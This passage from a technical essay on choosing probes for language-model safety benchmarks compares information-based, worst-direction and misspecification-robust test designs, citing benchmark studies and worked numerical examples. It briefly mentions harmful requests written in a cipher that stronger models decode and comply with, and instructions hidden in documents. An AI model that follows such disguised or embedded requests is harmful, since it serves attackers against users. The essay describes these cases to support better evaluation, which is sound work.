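Cost weighting also changed which tasks the researchers sampled most. An algebra task and a reading task called DROP, both fairly costly, fell out of the top ten, and the researchers sampled many more cheap reading questions and miscellaneous trivia. This did not worsen predictions of average accuracy. A safety evaluator should be more careful, since expensive tests often require a language model to work through a long task with tools. Krumdick and colleagues used mostly short tasks with clear answers, and they acknowledge that longer ones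 may require abilities that their items do not measure.

### How far the result goes

The experiment is good evidence for choosing probes by information, but weak evidence for preferring V-optimality to other criteria. Krumdick and colleagues say that V-optimality worked best in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. Neither the main text nor the appendices compare it with the D-, A- or E-criteria. The published comparisons are with random choice, an equal allocation across tasks, two clustering methods and ordinary Fisher information in a one-dimensional statistical model.

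V-optimality's advantage over the one-dimensional method depends on the application. When the researchers predicted results on a single benchmark from 16 of its own items, the one-dimensional method had an average error of 5.39 points and V-optimality 5.46. V-optimality did better when they predicted results on many different tasks from more than a few dozen probes.

When the researchers chose all the probes in advance, V-optimality also lost its lead at the largest budget, 1,024 items, to a separate regression for each task. They point out that this comparison is slightly unfair, because each regression is fitted to the task it predicts, while the latent dimensions have to serve for every task. But an evaluator who already knows the target tests and has a large budget has little reason not to use separate regressions.

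The main analysis left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers therefore tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not in their data, on 16 tasks. They used eight tasks to choose probes and the other eight to test predictions. Longer reasoning did not noticeably worsen the predictions, which is encouraging, but the test covered only one model and eight predicted tasks. The 65 models in the main data include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best models, and nearly all the tasks test capability.

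### Adaptive testing on six safety benchmarks

The closest evidence for safety is *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, which adapts a capability-testing method from *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025). Hofmann and colleagues fitted a one-dimensional statistical model to each benchmark and used the oldest rule for adaptive testing, which is to pick the most informative question at each step. They tested this on checkpoints of six language models, measuring how well a checkpoint's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark for the same ability. With ten questions, the average error was 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for the pass rate on random questions. With 500 questions, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1.

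Much of that improvement came from the scoring. With randomly chosen questions, item response theory scoring had an error of 14.1 places at ten questions and 8.4 at 500. Choosing the questions adaptively mainly made the results steadier from one checkpoint to the next. It also nearly eliminated questions with wrong answer keys, which appeared about 75 times as often in random sets of 100.

The safety study used between 29 and 82 language models per benchmark. The researchers held out ten language models at a time, fitted the statistical model to the others, and repeated this for 70 to 100 random splits. They counted a short test as a success if its ranking of the ten had a rank correlation of at least 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking (1 means the same order).

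| Benchmark | Probes in full | Adaptive probes needed | Rank correlation for a random sample of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

Adaptive testing needed only six of AIR-Bench's 5,694 probes, a reduction of 99.9%, but a random sample of 38 reached a correlation of 0.93, a reduction of over 99% with no statistical model. On HarmBench, random selection did as well as adaptive selection, and on SafetyBench it did far better, passing 0.90 at about 556 probes. Most of the reduction comes from how easy language models are to rank rather than from choosing the probes adaptively.

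Item response theory had a different advantage on Anthropic Red Team, where 67 of the 77 language models gave safe replies more than 95% of the time. An evaluator who looks only at pass rates could easily overlook the difference between 95.7% and 99.9%, but users would notice it, since the first score means 43 unsafe replies per thousand and the second means one. On the latent scale, the two scores were nearly five units apart.

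The study is limited because the researchers assumed a single trait for each benchmark, reduced graded judgements to safe or unsafe, and used only single prompts. They note that a language model can resist direct harmful requests and still follow instructions hidden in a document, which one trait cannot represent. They also measured success only by how well a short test ranked the ten language models, so a test could score perfectly even if it missed that all ten had become equally more dangerous.

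Supporters of maximising average information argue that evaluators can use the savings to cover more benchmarks, but the strength of this argument depends on how much there is to save. Collecting about 369,000 replies from 29 language models on SafetyBench and WMDP cost roughly $100, and at that price an evaluator could run both benchmarks in full. The argument is much stronger for tests that need human graders or hours of work by an AI agent, but those tests also have the fewest past results for fitting a statistical model.

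### New language models that differ from old ones

All these methods use old language models to decide how to test new ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines what happens when the new models are better than the old ones. It compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with each method estimating a new model's score on the full benchmark from 50 questions.

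They first drew the old and new language models at random from the same pool. They then took the weakest half as old and the strongest 30% as new, which is closer to what happens at a leading AI company. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

| Method | Similar language models | Stronger language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
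| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Item response theory combined with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random questions with corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression was among the best methods for familiar language models and one of the worst for stronger ones. Krumdick and colleagues split their language models at random, so the 55 in training would usually have included closely related models of other sizes for a test model such as Qwen2.5-32B. Their average error of under 7 points therefore reflects the easier case of familiar models, and their only test of the harder case was a small check on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

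The objection is weaker against item response theory than against regression. With stronger language models, the error of item response theory rose to roughly that of a random sample, so an evaluator who used it would have wasted some effort but would not have been badly misled. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found a much smaller loss when they predicted the scores of 27 newly released language models using only data from before each release. With five known scores, the median error was 4.83 points. They predicted whole benchmark scores rather than answers to single questions, and a median does not show the worst cases. Still, newly released models may differ less from earlier ones than the two groups of models in the split by Zhang and colleagues differ from each other.

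The last method in the table, augmented inverse propensity weighting, is a practical answer to the problem. The evaluator asks a random sample of questions, predicts the results on every question, and corrects for how easy or hard the sample was. Suppose the new language model passes 90% of the sampled questions, and the predictions average 85% on those questions but 80% on the rest. The sample was probably easy, so the evaluator lowers the estimate to about 85%. Even if the predictions are useless, a large enough sample still gives the right answer. The method beat plain random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, even for stronger language models. A Bayesian extension in *BayesAME* (2026) matches or improves on it.

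The correction works because the questions are a random sample, so an evaluator cannot apply it in the same way to probes chosen by V-optimality. The evaluator could split the budget, choosing some probes for their information and the rest at random as a check. If the two sets give different estimates, the new language model probably differs from the old ones in a way the statistical model does not capture.

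Zhang and colleagues conclude that clever question selection matters little, and that random sampling with twice the data beats every method. Their averages support the second claim for stronger language models, where 100 random questions had an error of 3.1 points. The averages contradict it for similar models, where 100 random questions had an error of 3.3 points and the best method reached 2.7 with only 50. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) challenge the first claim in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. They chose questions that track the total score without duplicating one another, and fitted a more flexible regression. This did better than regression on random questions once they had results from about 30 earlier language models.

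Still, random sampling is hard to beat by much. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, found an average error of 3.47 points for random subsets of various sizes across 44 text benchmarks. Their method, which draws many random subsets and keeps the one that best matches the results of a few cheap language models, reduced this to 2.92. Its larger benefit was avoiding the few random subsets that are much too easy or too hard. Because language models tend to fail on the same questions, such a subset gives wrong scores for nearly all of them at once, and testing more models does not average out the error. For a safety team, a subset that is too easy could make a whole generation of language models look safer than it is.

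### From average scores to missed failures

An evaluator can use an accurate average to estimate roughly how often a language model fails on existing tests. The average can also expose a thin direction or show that a new checkpoint refuses fewer harmful requests than the last one. When a language model is mostly safe, adaptive testing finds failures faster than random testing because it selects probes with about an even chance of an unsafe reply. If a language model passes 97% of a benchmark, 50 random probes will reveal one or two failures on average, while 50 well-matched probes could reveal twenty or more, all of kinds that the benchmark's writers had already thought of.

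The average doesn't show where the failures are. In the experiment with 112 tasks, a prediction 50 points too high on one task would add less than half a point to the average error. An evaluator who saw only the average would have no reason to look at that task, even if it were the one about bioweapons.

A short test also shows fewer failures than a long one, however well it predicts the score. A language model that replies unsafely to 10% of AIR-Bench would produce about 569 unsafe replies in a full run, which somebody could read for patterns, while six adaptive probes would produce six at most. Zeng and Papailiopoulos similarly say of their own method that a predictable score does not make a benchmark unnecessary, because running it can still show where a language model fails.

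New failures are the most likely to be missed. When all the training models had passed an item, Krumdick and colleagues could not fit its parameters, so they predicted that the new language model would pass too. This is sensible for estimating an average, since the prediction will usually be right. But if the new language model is the first to fail that item, the prediction hides the result that a safety team needs. A similar problem affects the hardest questions. Hofmann and colleagues warn that questions no earlier language model could answer all get the same maximum difficulty, and they recommend refitting the statistical model regularly.

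Some probes can look defective because they find a new kind of failure. For example, a weak language model cannot read a harmful request written in a cipher, so it gives a harmless reply, while a strong one reads the request and complies. If the stronger models are also safer on ordinary probes, the models that are safer elsewhere will do worse on this one. The usual formula allows only positive discriminations, so it would give the probe a value near zero, as it would a probe with a faulty scoring rule. An evaluator who selects for information would then leave it out of the suite, although it is the one probe that shows the stronger models to be less safe. Somebody should read the replies before such probes are discarded.

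## The case for covering the worst-measured direction

Before release, nobody can predict which combination of a chatbot's tendencies users and attackers will expose, because people use it for things its developer never imagined and attackers keep trying new approaches until one works. Failures also differ enormously in severity. Guiding a competent stranger through making a nerve agent does more harm than thousands of evasive answers about tax. A supporter of worst-direction coverage would therefore guarantee some minimum precision in every direction and accept slightly worse average precision.

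The 100-probe example shows how useful this guarantee is. Suppose a company requires minimum levels of strictness and truthfulness, and its new language model falls half a unit short on one of them. The evaluator approves the model if the estimate reaches the required level. If the errors are normally distributed, the chances of approving it by mistake are as follows.

| Split (strictness / truthfulness probes) | Model not strict enough | Model not truthful enough | Average of the two |
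|---|---|---|---|
| D, 50/50 | 0.02% | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| A, 33/67 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| E, 20/80 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The E split misses 1.3% of shortfalls, whether they lie in one trait or any blend of the two. If both kinds of shortfall are equally common, the A split misses slightly fewer and the D split clearly more. But if nine shortfalls in ten are in strictness, the A and D splits both miss about 0.4%, while the E split still misses 1.3%. The E split is a good choice for an evaluator who cannot rule out that untruthful models are common, or who thinks they would do much more damage than models that fall short in strictness.

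Engineers have the same worry about D-optimality. Laky, Lilonfe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Experimental Design using Eigenvalue-Based Criteria with Pyomo.DoE*, add the E-criterion to a software package for planning physical experiments. They point out that a D-optimal experiment can leave some parameters very uncertain, because the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues and doubling a large one raises it as much as doubling a small one.

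### The evaluator against an opponent

An E-optimal suite is the evaluator's best choice in a game against an imaginary opponent. The evaluator chooses the probes, then the opponent sees them and chooses a direction, a unit vector u, for which the evaluator must estimate uᵀθ. The variance of that estimate is uᵀM⁻¹u, and the opponent picks the u that maximizes it. The maximum is 1/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of M, so the evaluator should choose the suite with the largest λ.

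Tarek (2026), in *A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design*, reaches E-optimality by starting from c-optimality. An evaluator who knows which combination of parameters matters can use c-optimality, while E-optimality suits one who does not trust anybody's choice of combination.

To solve the game for the 100-probe example, suppose that the opponent has to commit first, putting a weight q on strictness and 1−q on truthfulness. A strictness probe gives 1 unit of information, so it is worth q to the evaluator. A truthfulness probe gives 0.25 units and is worth 0.25(1−q). The evaluator will run whichever kind is worth more, so the opponent's best plan is to make them equal:

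q = 0.25(1−q), which gives q = 0.2

With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, every probe is worth 0.2 units, so the evaluator cannot get more than 0.2 per probe. The evaluator can also guarantee 0.2 without knowing the weights, by using a fifth of the probes to measure strictness and the rest to measure truthfulness. The average information per probe is then 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 about strictness and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 about truthfulness, so every weighted average of the two is also 0.2. Neither player can do better, so 0.2 is the value of the game. Over 100 probes, the total is 20, which is the smallest eigenvalue of the E split.

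This reasoning also gives a test for E-optimality, much as the equivalence theorem does for D-optimality. A design is E-optimal if the opponent can choose weights under which no available probe gives more information than the design's smallest eigenvalue per probe. *Optimal Approximate Designs for Comparison with Control in Dose-Escalation Studies* (2015) states the general condition, in which the weights form a matrix with trace 1 and no negative eigenvalues.

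An opponent who picks a direction before seeing the suite must sometimes keep it secret to do as well as one who picks afterward. *E-Optimal Designs for Polynomial Regression* (Pukelsheim and Studden, 1993) gives an example that amounts to a pool with probes for every blend of two traits, all equally informative. If the opponent must announce the direction in advance, the evaluator can run only probes that point that way and get the full information from each. If the opponent chooses after seeing the suite, the evaluator's best plan is to spread the probes evenly, which gives half as much information about the chosen direction. An opponent who goes first can also hold the evaluator to half by drawing the direction at random and revealing only the odds. A suite built around a single named threat can therefore look twice as precise as one built for an unknown threat, but this is not a sign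 of better coverage.

### Who sets the weights

An evaluator who cares about averages might minimise a weighted average of the two variances, q/n₁ + (1−q) × 4/n₂. The best split has √q strictness probes for every 2√(1−q) truthfulness probes. With the opponent's weights, this ratio is 1 to 4, the same as the E split. So worst-direction coverage is average information under particular weights, which statisticians call least favourable. *A new interpretation of optimality for E-optimal designs in linear regression models* (1993) proves a related result, that in linear models an E-optimal design also minimises a weighted norm (a kind of average) of the variances of several combinations.

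The same formula gives the weights that would justify each of the other splits.

| Split | Weight on strictness | Weight on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| D, 50/50 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A, 33/67 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E, 20/80 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Seen this way, the dispute is partly about who sets the weights. An evaluator who chooses the D split in effect puts 80% of the weight on strictness, only because strictness probes are more informative. One who chooses the E split puts 80% on truthfulness because truthfulness probes are less informative. Neither weight reflects the harm that a lax or untruthful language model would cause. If each truthfulness probe gave only 0.01 units, the opponent's weight on truthfulness would rise to 99%, though users would be in no more danger.

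This is the least convincing part of the game as a model of an attacker, because the opponent targets what the evaluator has measured least precisely, while a jailbreaker looks for the language model's weaknesses. These targets would often coincide if developers fixed every failure their tests revealed, since the remaining failures would tend to lie where the tests were imprecise. That is plausible for thin directions, but nobody appears to have measured it.

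### Scaling by severity

The E split depends on the units used for each trait, so a critic can object that the "worst" direction is only a result of arbitrary units. Choosing the units by severity of harm answers this objection.

Suppose an expert panel judges that a one-unit error in strictness does three times as much harm as a one-unit error in truthfulness. In units of harm, the variances are 9/n₁ and 4/n₂, and the E-optimal split between strictness and truthfulness moves from 20/80 to 69/31. The worst direction is now the one in which the evaluator's mistakes would be most harmful, which is much closer to what a safety team wants to know.

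However, this approach depends on the panel being right. If the experts had put the severity ratio at 1.5 instead of 3, the E-optimal split would have been 36/64. The A-optimal split would have moved less, from 60/40 to 43/57, because the ratio of probes depends on the severity ratio under A-optimality and on its square under E-optimality. The D-optimal split doesn't depend on severity, so it would have stayed at 50/50. Even a rough judgement of severity seems better than a unit that depends on the sample of language models, because a panel can at least publish its ratio and defend it.

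### Directions that do not matter

A direction can be hard to measure but harmless. If the example gains a third dimension, wordiness, whose probes give only 0.05 units each, the E split becomes 4 probes for strictness, 16 for truthfulness and 80 for wordiness. Every variance is now 0.25, five times what it was for strictness and truthfulness, the two traits that matter, because four fifths of the budget goes to measuring wordiness.

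The sensible response is to restrict the opponent to directions that could do harm. Test designers already make a similar distinction when testing people. *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2026) sets out separate selection rules for tests in which some abilities are "intentional" and others are a nuisance, such as reading ability in a mathematics exam.

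Pukelsheim and Studden define E-optimality for a chosen subset of parameters. The evaluator inverts M, takes the block of M⁻¹ for the dimensions of interest, and maximises the smallest eigenvalue of that block's inverse. This criterion accounts for confusion between dimensions. If the truthfulness probes also load on wordiness, the evaluator needs only enough wordiness probes to tell the two apart. If they do not, the evaluator needs no wordiness probes and the split returns to 20/80.

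This reply weakens the original argument, which was that nobody knows which directions will matter, because someone now has to judge a direction harmless and may be wrong. Declaring a direction harmless is much easier than naming the one that matters, though, and an evaluator who is unsure about a direction can give it a low severity instead of dropping it.

A direction that no available probe can measure is a worse problem than a harmless one. *LLM-IDEA* (2026), which presents an AI agent that plans scientific experiments, compared D-optimality, A-optimality and several other rules on tasks with such directions. Under every rule, the agent spent one experiment per round on a task that could not succeed, while a preliminary check of which directions the experiments could identify required none. The comparison left out E-optimality, which would not have helped either. The paper recommends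 checking for unmeasurable directions first and then using A-optimality. The evidence for using A-optimality is weaker, because the researchers scored the rules by parameter error, which A-optimality minimises. An evaluator who finds an unmeasurable direction needs to write new probes before optimising anything.

### Robust designs and a published comparison

An evaluator never knows the smallest eigenvalue exactly, because it depends on estimated loadings and a guess at θ. An error in either can lead the evaluator to misidentify the worst-measured direction. In the 100-probe example, the language model might be as strict as the evaluator guessed or, as in the earlier bad guess, two units stricter. An evaluator who thinks both cases are equally likely could respond in several ways.

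| Approach | Split | Largest variance if the guess is right | Largest variance if the model is stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the guess | 20/80 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Minimise the average over both cases | 65/35 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Minimise the worse of the two (minimax) | 78/22 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Averaging looks best here, because the evaluator gives up little in the bad case and gains a good deal in the lucky one. But if the evaluator had averaged the smallest eigenvalue instead of the largest variance, the answer would have been 20/80, because the large eigenvalue in the lucky case would have dominated the average. A Bayesian version of E-optimality should therefore average the largest variance.

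*On the number of support points of maximin and Bayesian optimal designs* (2007) explains why worst-case D-optimal designs usually have more distinct test points than Bayesian ones, and notes that the number tends to grow with the uncertainty in both cases. This helps a safety suite because a more varied set of prompts gives more chances to notice something unexpected.

*Optimal Experiment Design for Large-Scale Inverse Problems with Enhanced Robustness to Model Uncertainties* (Aquino, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on a problem in mechanical engineering. The researchers simulated a tiered structure and chose where to place vibration sensors on it to estimate six unknown loads at its base. They had 267 possible combinations of position and orientation to choose from. The stiffness and density of the structure's columns were uncertain, so they drew 1,000 possible versions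 of the structure and its vibration frequency, then compared sensor layouts designed for the average version with layouts designed for all 1,000.

Allowing for the uncertainty made a large difference when layouts were judged by their worst case, but a negligible one when they were judged by average performance. According to the paper, this result depends on the structure and does not generalise. The layouts were also tested on the same 1,000 versions used to design them, so the worst-case gain may look larger than it would on new versions.

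A second comparison in the same study shows that a design that protects against one worst case may not protect against another. The D-optimal layout had the smallest maximum prediction variance across positions on the structure, while the layout designed for average variance had a lower average, 4.48 against 4.62 times the measurement noise. But for some versions of the material, the D-optimal layout did much worse than the average-variance layout. Similarly, a safety suite that covers every latent dimension for an ordinary language model could still be poor for an unusual one.

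### Compromise designs

An evaluator can compromise between the D- and E-criteria, and can compare compromises by their efficiency on each. A suite of 100 probes has a D-efficiency of 90% if the D-optimal design could do as well on the D-criterion with 90 probes. E-efficiency is the equivalent measure for the E-criterion.

One compromise is the earlier floor on precision, which allows no variance above 0.06. Another is a compound criterion, which maximises a weighted combination of the two efficiencies, such as D-efficiency to the power 1−w times E-efficiency to the power w. A third is a maximin-efficient design, which makes the lower of the two efficiencies as high as possible.

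For the last of these in the 100-probe example, let n₁ be the number of strictness probes and n₂ the number of truthfulness probes. The D-efficiency is √(n₁n₂)/50 and, with at least 20 strictness probes, the E-efficiency is n₂/80. Between 20 and 50 strictness probes, moving probes from truthfulness to strictness raises the D-efficiency and lowers the E-efficiency. The two are equal when n₁/n₂ = 2500/6400, which gives a split of about 28 strictness probes to 72 truthfulness probes.

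| Rule | Split | D-efficiency | E-efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimality | 50/50 | 100% | 63% |
| Floor (no variance above 0.06) | 33/67 | 94% | 84% |
| Maximin efficiency | 28/72 | 90% | 90% |
| Compound, w = 0.5 | 25/75 | 87% | 94% |
| E-optimality | 20/80 | 80% | 100% |

The 28/72 split is 90% efficient on each of the pure criteria and 99% on the A-criterion, so the choice between the pure criteria seems to matter little here. The compromise loses more when probes differ more in quality. If truthfulness probes gave 0.01 units each, no split could guarantee more than 80% efficiency on both pure criteria.

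A floor is easier to explain to a regulator than a compound criterion but harder to optimise, and the two often lead to the same designs. *The Statistical Compass* cites a theorem by Cook and Wong that, under the usual conditions, varying the weight in a compound criterion recovers the designs that a floor would produce. Here, w = 1/3 gives a 33/67 split, the same as the floor of 0.06. Maximin efficiency requires neither a floor nor a weight, and *A Maximin Φp-Efficient Design for Multivariate GLM* (2020) extends it to the class of statistical models that includes the logistic formula. The evaluator maximises the lowest efficiency over a set of possible models and can check the result with an equivalence theorem.

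Jack Kiefer's family of criteria offers another kind of compromise. Tarek describes how one exponent, p, connects the standard criteria: D-optimality is the limit as p approaches 0, A-optimality has p = −1, and E-optimality is the limit as p goes to minus infinity. An evaluator can choose any value of p in between, and p = −3 gives a 26/74 split.

Some apparent compromises are worse than they look. Laky and colleagues also discuss minimising the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, which rewards balance. They recommend it only as a supplement, because a perfectly balanced design can still provide very little information, as with two strictness probes and eight truthfulness probes. Compound criteria don't always give the best all-round design either. *Comparing robustness properties of optimal designs under standard and compound criteria* (2017) evaluated 16-run designs on criteria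 other than the ones used to produce them, and found that designs from modified D- and A-criteria performed better than those from compound criteria.

Worst-direction coverage may be most useful for repairing a suite that already exists. *Optimal Spectral Design with Prior Information* (2026) adds the information from earlier tests to the matrix before choosing new ones. If an evaluator has already run the 50/50 split and can run another 100 probes, E-optimality puts all of them on truthfulness. The variances end up at 0.02 and 0.027. Planning all 200 probes together would have made both 0.025, so starting with the wrong criterion did little lasting damage.

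### Use in evaluating language models

No published evaluation of a language model appears to choose its probes by E-optimality. Krumdick and colleagues used V-optimality, while Hofmann and colleagues assumed a single ability, which leaves only one direction to measure. One method in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* adds the probe that most reduces the sum of the standard errors over earlier language models, so it also optimizes an average. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of a deployed AI agent that changes over time, uses several dimensions and selects questions by D-optimality.

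The closest uses are in training language models on people's preferences between pairs of replies, where developers have to decide which replies to compare. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses D-optimality, although it argues that weak measurement in any direction can lead to ranking replies wrongly, which sounds like an argument for E-optimality. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) uses an E-optimal design in a theoretical analysis. It proves that a design computed from a large enough sample of prompts will, with high probability, achieve at least half of the best possible smallest eigenvalue. A similar guarantee for safety suites would partly answer the worry about estimating that eigenvalue.

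The neglect is probably due partly to computational difficulty. *Gradient flow for finding E-optimal designs* (2026) explains that the smallest eigenvalue has no derivative where two or more eigenvalues tie for smallest, so ordinary optimisation methods can fail there. Ties are common at the optimum because the evaluator keeps moving probes to the worst direction until another is equally bad. In the 100-probe example, both eigenvalues are 20. In the optimal designs that *E-optimal designs for second-order response surface models* (2014) gives for curved surfaces, at least three eigenvalues tie. E-optimal designs can also take more work to compute. For a clinical-trial problem, *Adaptive Experimentation for Censored Survival Outcomes* (2026) has an explicit formula for A-optimality but needs repeated computation for D and E.

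These difficulties are manageable for a suite with a few latent dimensions, and *Gradient flow for finding E-optimal designs* notes that E-optimal designs sometimes give more efficient estimates than D-optimal ones. But results elsewhere are mixed, and in one simulated exam for people, E-optimality did worse than choosing questions at random. The method also needs a pool of probes with known loadings. The argument for covering every direction is strongest for safety-critical tasks that require comprehensive coverage, but *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that these tasks, like new benchmarks, may not have such a pool.

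## The case for testing beyond the statistical model

Maximising average information and covering the worst-measured direction both rely on a statistical model fitted to the results of earlier language models. If a new language model misbehaves in a way that those results never showed, neither approach will direct testing towards the failure. The remedy is to spend part of the budget on probes chosen without the statistical model, either drawn at random or spread out as widely as possible.

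Setting aside some probes to test beyond the statistical model reduces precision only slightly. If an evaluator sets aside 20 of 100 probes, standard errors rise by about 12%, even if those 20 contribute nothing to the estimates. If an unmodelled behaviour appears in one prompt out of ten, 20 random prompts have an 88% chance of eliciting it. If it appears in one prompt out of a thousand, the chance is 2%. So the argument for setting probes aside is strongest for failures that are common but that nobody has thought of.

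### A straight line fitted to a curve

Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, worked out what happens when statisticians choose tests for a model that is slightly wrong. In their simplest case, an experimenter measures a response y at various values of x and fits a straight line to predict y for every x between −1 and 1. But y also contains a term βx², so the true relationship is a curve.

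If the relationship were straight, the experimenter should run half the tests at −1 and half at 1, because widely separated tests give the most precise slope. Suppose instead that the true relationship is y = x². At both ends y is 1, so the fitted line is flat at a height of 1. It is right at the ends, where the tests are, and wrong by 1 in the middle, where the true value is 0. If the experimenter spreads the tests evenly, the line is flat at 1/3, which is the average of x² over the interval, and is wrong by 2/3 at the ends and by 1/3 in the middle.

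Box and Draper separate the error that comes from noise (variance) from the error that comes from fitting the wrong shape (bias). Let N be the number of tests, σ² the variance of the noise and c the average of x² over the tests. If the tests are symmetrical about zero, the averages over the whole interval are

variance = (σ²/N) × (1 + 1/(3c))

squared bias = β² × ((c − 1/3)² + 4/45)

| Tests | c | Variance, in units of σ²/N | Squared bias, in units of β² |
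|---|---|---|---|
| Half at each end | 1 | 4/3 | 8/15 |
| Spread evenly | 1/3 | 2 | 4/45 |

Spreading the tests evenly raises the variance by half but cuts the squared bias to one sixth. No choice of tests can remove the remaining squared bias of 4/45, because a straight line cannot fit a curve exactly.

The even spread has the lower total error whenever Nβ²/σ² is above 1.5. With σ = 1 and 100 tests, that means any β above 0.12, a bend few people would see in a plot of the results. With 10,000 tests, the threshold falls to 0.012. More tests reduce the variance but not the bias, so the design at the two ends does worse by comparison as the number of tests grows.

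Experimenters do not know β, so Box and Draper also looked for the best design under various assumptions about it. They described each design by √c, the typical distance of a test from the centre, which is 1 for tests at the ends and 0.58 for an even spread. When noise and wrong shape contribute equally to the error, the best √c is 0.62. When noise contributes four times as much as wrong shape, the best √c is still only 0.72. They suggested that a statistician who has to ignore either noise or wrong shape might do better to ignore noise.

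Testing only at the two ends also gives the experimenter no way to check the model, as *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators* (2021) notes. A straight line can pass through any two averages, so a million tests at −1 and 1 would never reveal the curve. Box and Draper wanted a design to have a good chance of exposing a wrong model, but they found that this aim can also be taken too far. The design most sensitive to an x² term puts all but two tests at the centre and the remaining two equally far out on either side. They thought this design unwise because the true function might contain an x³ term instead.

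### Designs that allow for a wrong model

Box and Draper knew what kind of error they were guarding against. Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, lets the truth depart from the fitted model in any shape, up to a fixed overall size, and assumes the worst shape. The criterion to minimise is

(1 − ν) × variance + ν × largest squared bias

where ν, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the experimenter distrusts the model. At ν = 0 the answer is the I-optimal design, which considers only variance. At ν = 1 it is the even spread. An experimenter can also minimise the variance subject to a cap on the bias, or the reverse, and Wiens proves that these approaches lead to the same family of designs.

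For a straight line and 40 possible values of x, moving the tests from the two ends to an even spread raises Wiens's measure of variance from 54 to 80 and cuts the largest squared bias from 20 to 1. The improvement is greater than in Box and Draper's example because the worst shape is now one where results at the two tested points differ from results everywhere else, rather than a gentle curve. A language model trained on a published benchmark would depart from the statistical model in much the same way, by doing well on the benchmark's prompts and worse on others.

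Another approach is to choose the tests as if a much more flexible model were true, and then fit the simpler one. *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (2023) suggests a model with a separate average for every combination of settings, which would be useless for prediction but is more likely to be close to the truth. The method in the 2021 paper on random designs draws the test points at random and weights the results so that the estimates converge on the right values as tests accumulate. Bias then becomes negligible compared with variance, which reverses Box and Draper's conclusion. The correction for random samples that Zhang and colleagues used on benchmarks also works when the predictions are poor.

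Space-filling designs choose tests without a statistical model. *Sequential Designs for Filling Output Spaces* (2023) describes two common kinds. A maximin design makes the smallest distance between any two tests as large as possible, while a minimax design makes the largest distance from any point to its nearest test as small as possible. With five tests between −1 and 1, the maximin design uses −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The minimax design uses −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, so no point is more than 0.2 from a test.

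Maximin designs can waste tests when there are several variables. For nine tests on a square, the maximin design is a 3 × 3 grid, which includes only three values of each variable. If one variable doesn't matter, the experimenter has tested each value of the other variable three times. A Latin hypercube avoids this by dividing each variable's range into as many slices as there are tests and using every slice once. Statisticians often look for the Latin hypercube with the largest minimum distance between tests, but it is hard to find, and *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (2025) reports that most studies use an approximate solution.

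Adaptive testing does not solve the problem, because early results do not necessarily steer later tests towards where the model is wrong. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) explains that for linear models with a fixed amount of noise, the best next test does not depend on the results so far. An adaptive experimenter therefore chooses the same tests as one who plans them all in advance, and gets the same bias. The paper also finds bias in a nonlinear case. In both cases, the bias grew as the model became more wrong and shrank when the experimenter assumed noisier measurements.

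### Optimal doses for sea urchins

Few studies have run optimal, robust and conventional designs on the same real problem. *Failure of Optimal Design Theory?* (Cui, Collins and colleagues, 2025) did so with sea urchin embryos, which toxicologists use to measure how poisonous a substance is. For each dose, the researchers counted the embryos that were normal, those with a deformity called radialisation, and those that were dead or otherwise abnormal. They used a logistic model, related to the formula for safety probes.

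In the summer of 2022, the toxicologist Michael Collins ran experiments on nine days. He chose the doses from experience and spread them widely, usually over six to nine levels. The researchers then fitted their statistical model to the results and used it to calculate optimal designs. The D-optimal design used three doses, and the c-optimal design for estimating the dose that radialises half the embryos (the RD50) used only one.

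The researchers then ran a compromise between the D- and c-optimal designs, with three doses and an untreated control group. The fitted curve matched the new results poorly, and the standard errors were larger than they had hoped. They suspected that the sea urchins had changed genetically since the summer. In early 2024 they tried two robust designs, which averaged the criterion over the nine sets of estimates from the summer.

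The table compares the four designs after scaling for the number of embryos. Each efficiency is relative to the best design, and the ranges cover four sets of parameter values, one from each experiment.

| Design | D-efficiency | Efficiency for the RD50 |
|---|---|---|
| Collins's spread-out doses | 100% | 53–77% |
| Compromise between D and c | 83–94% | 80–100% |
| Robust D-optimal | 90–99% | 37–76% |
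| Robust compromise | 82–95% | 58–100% |

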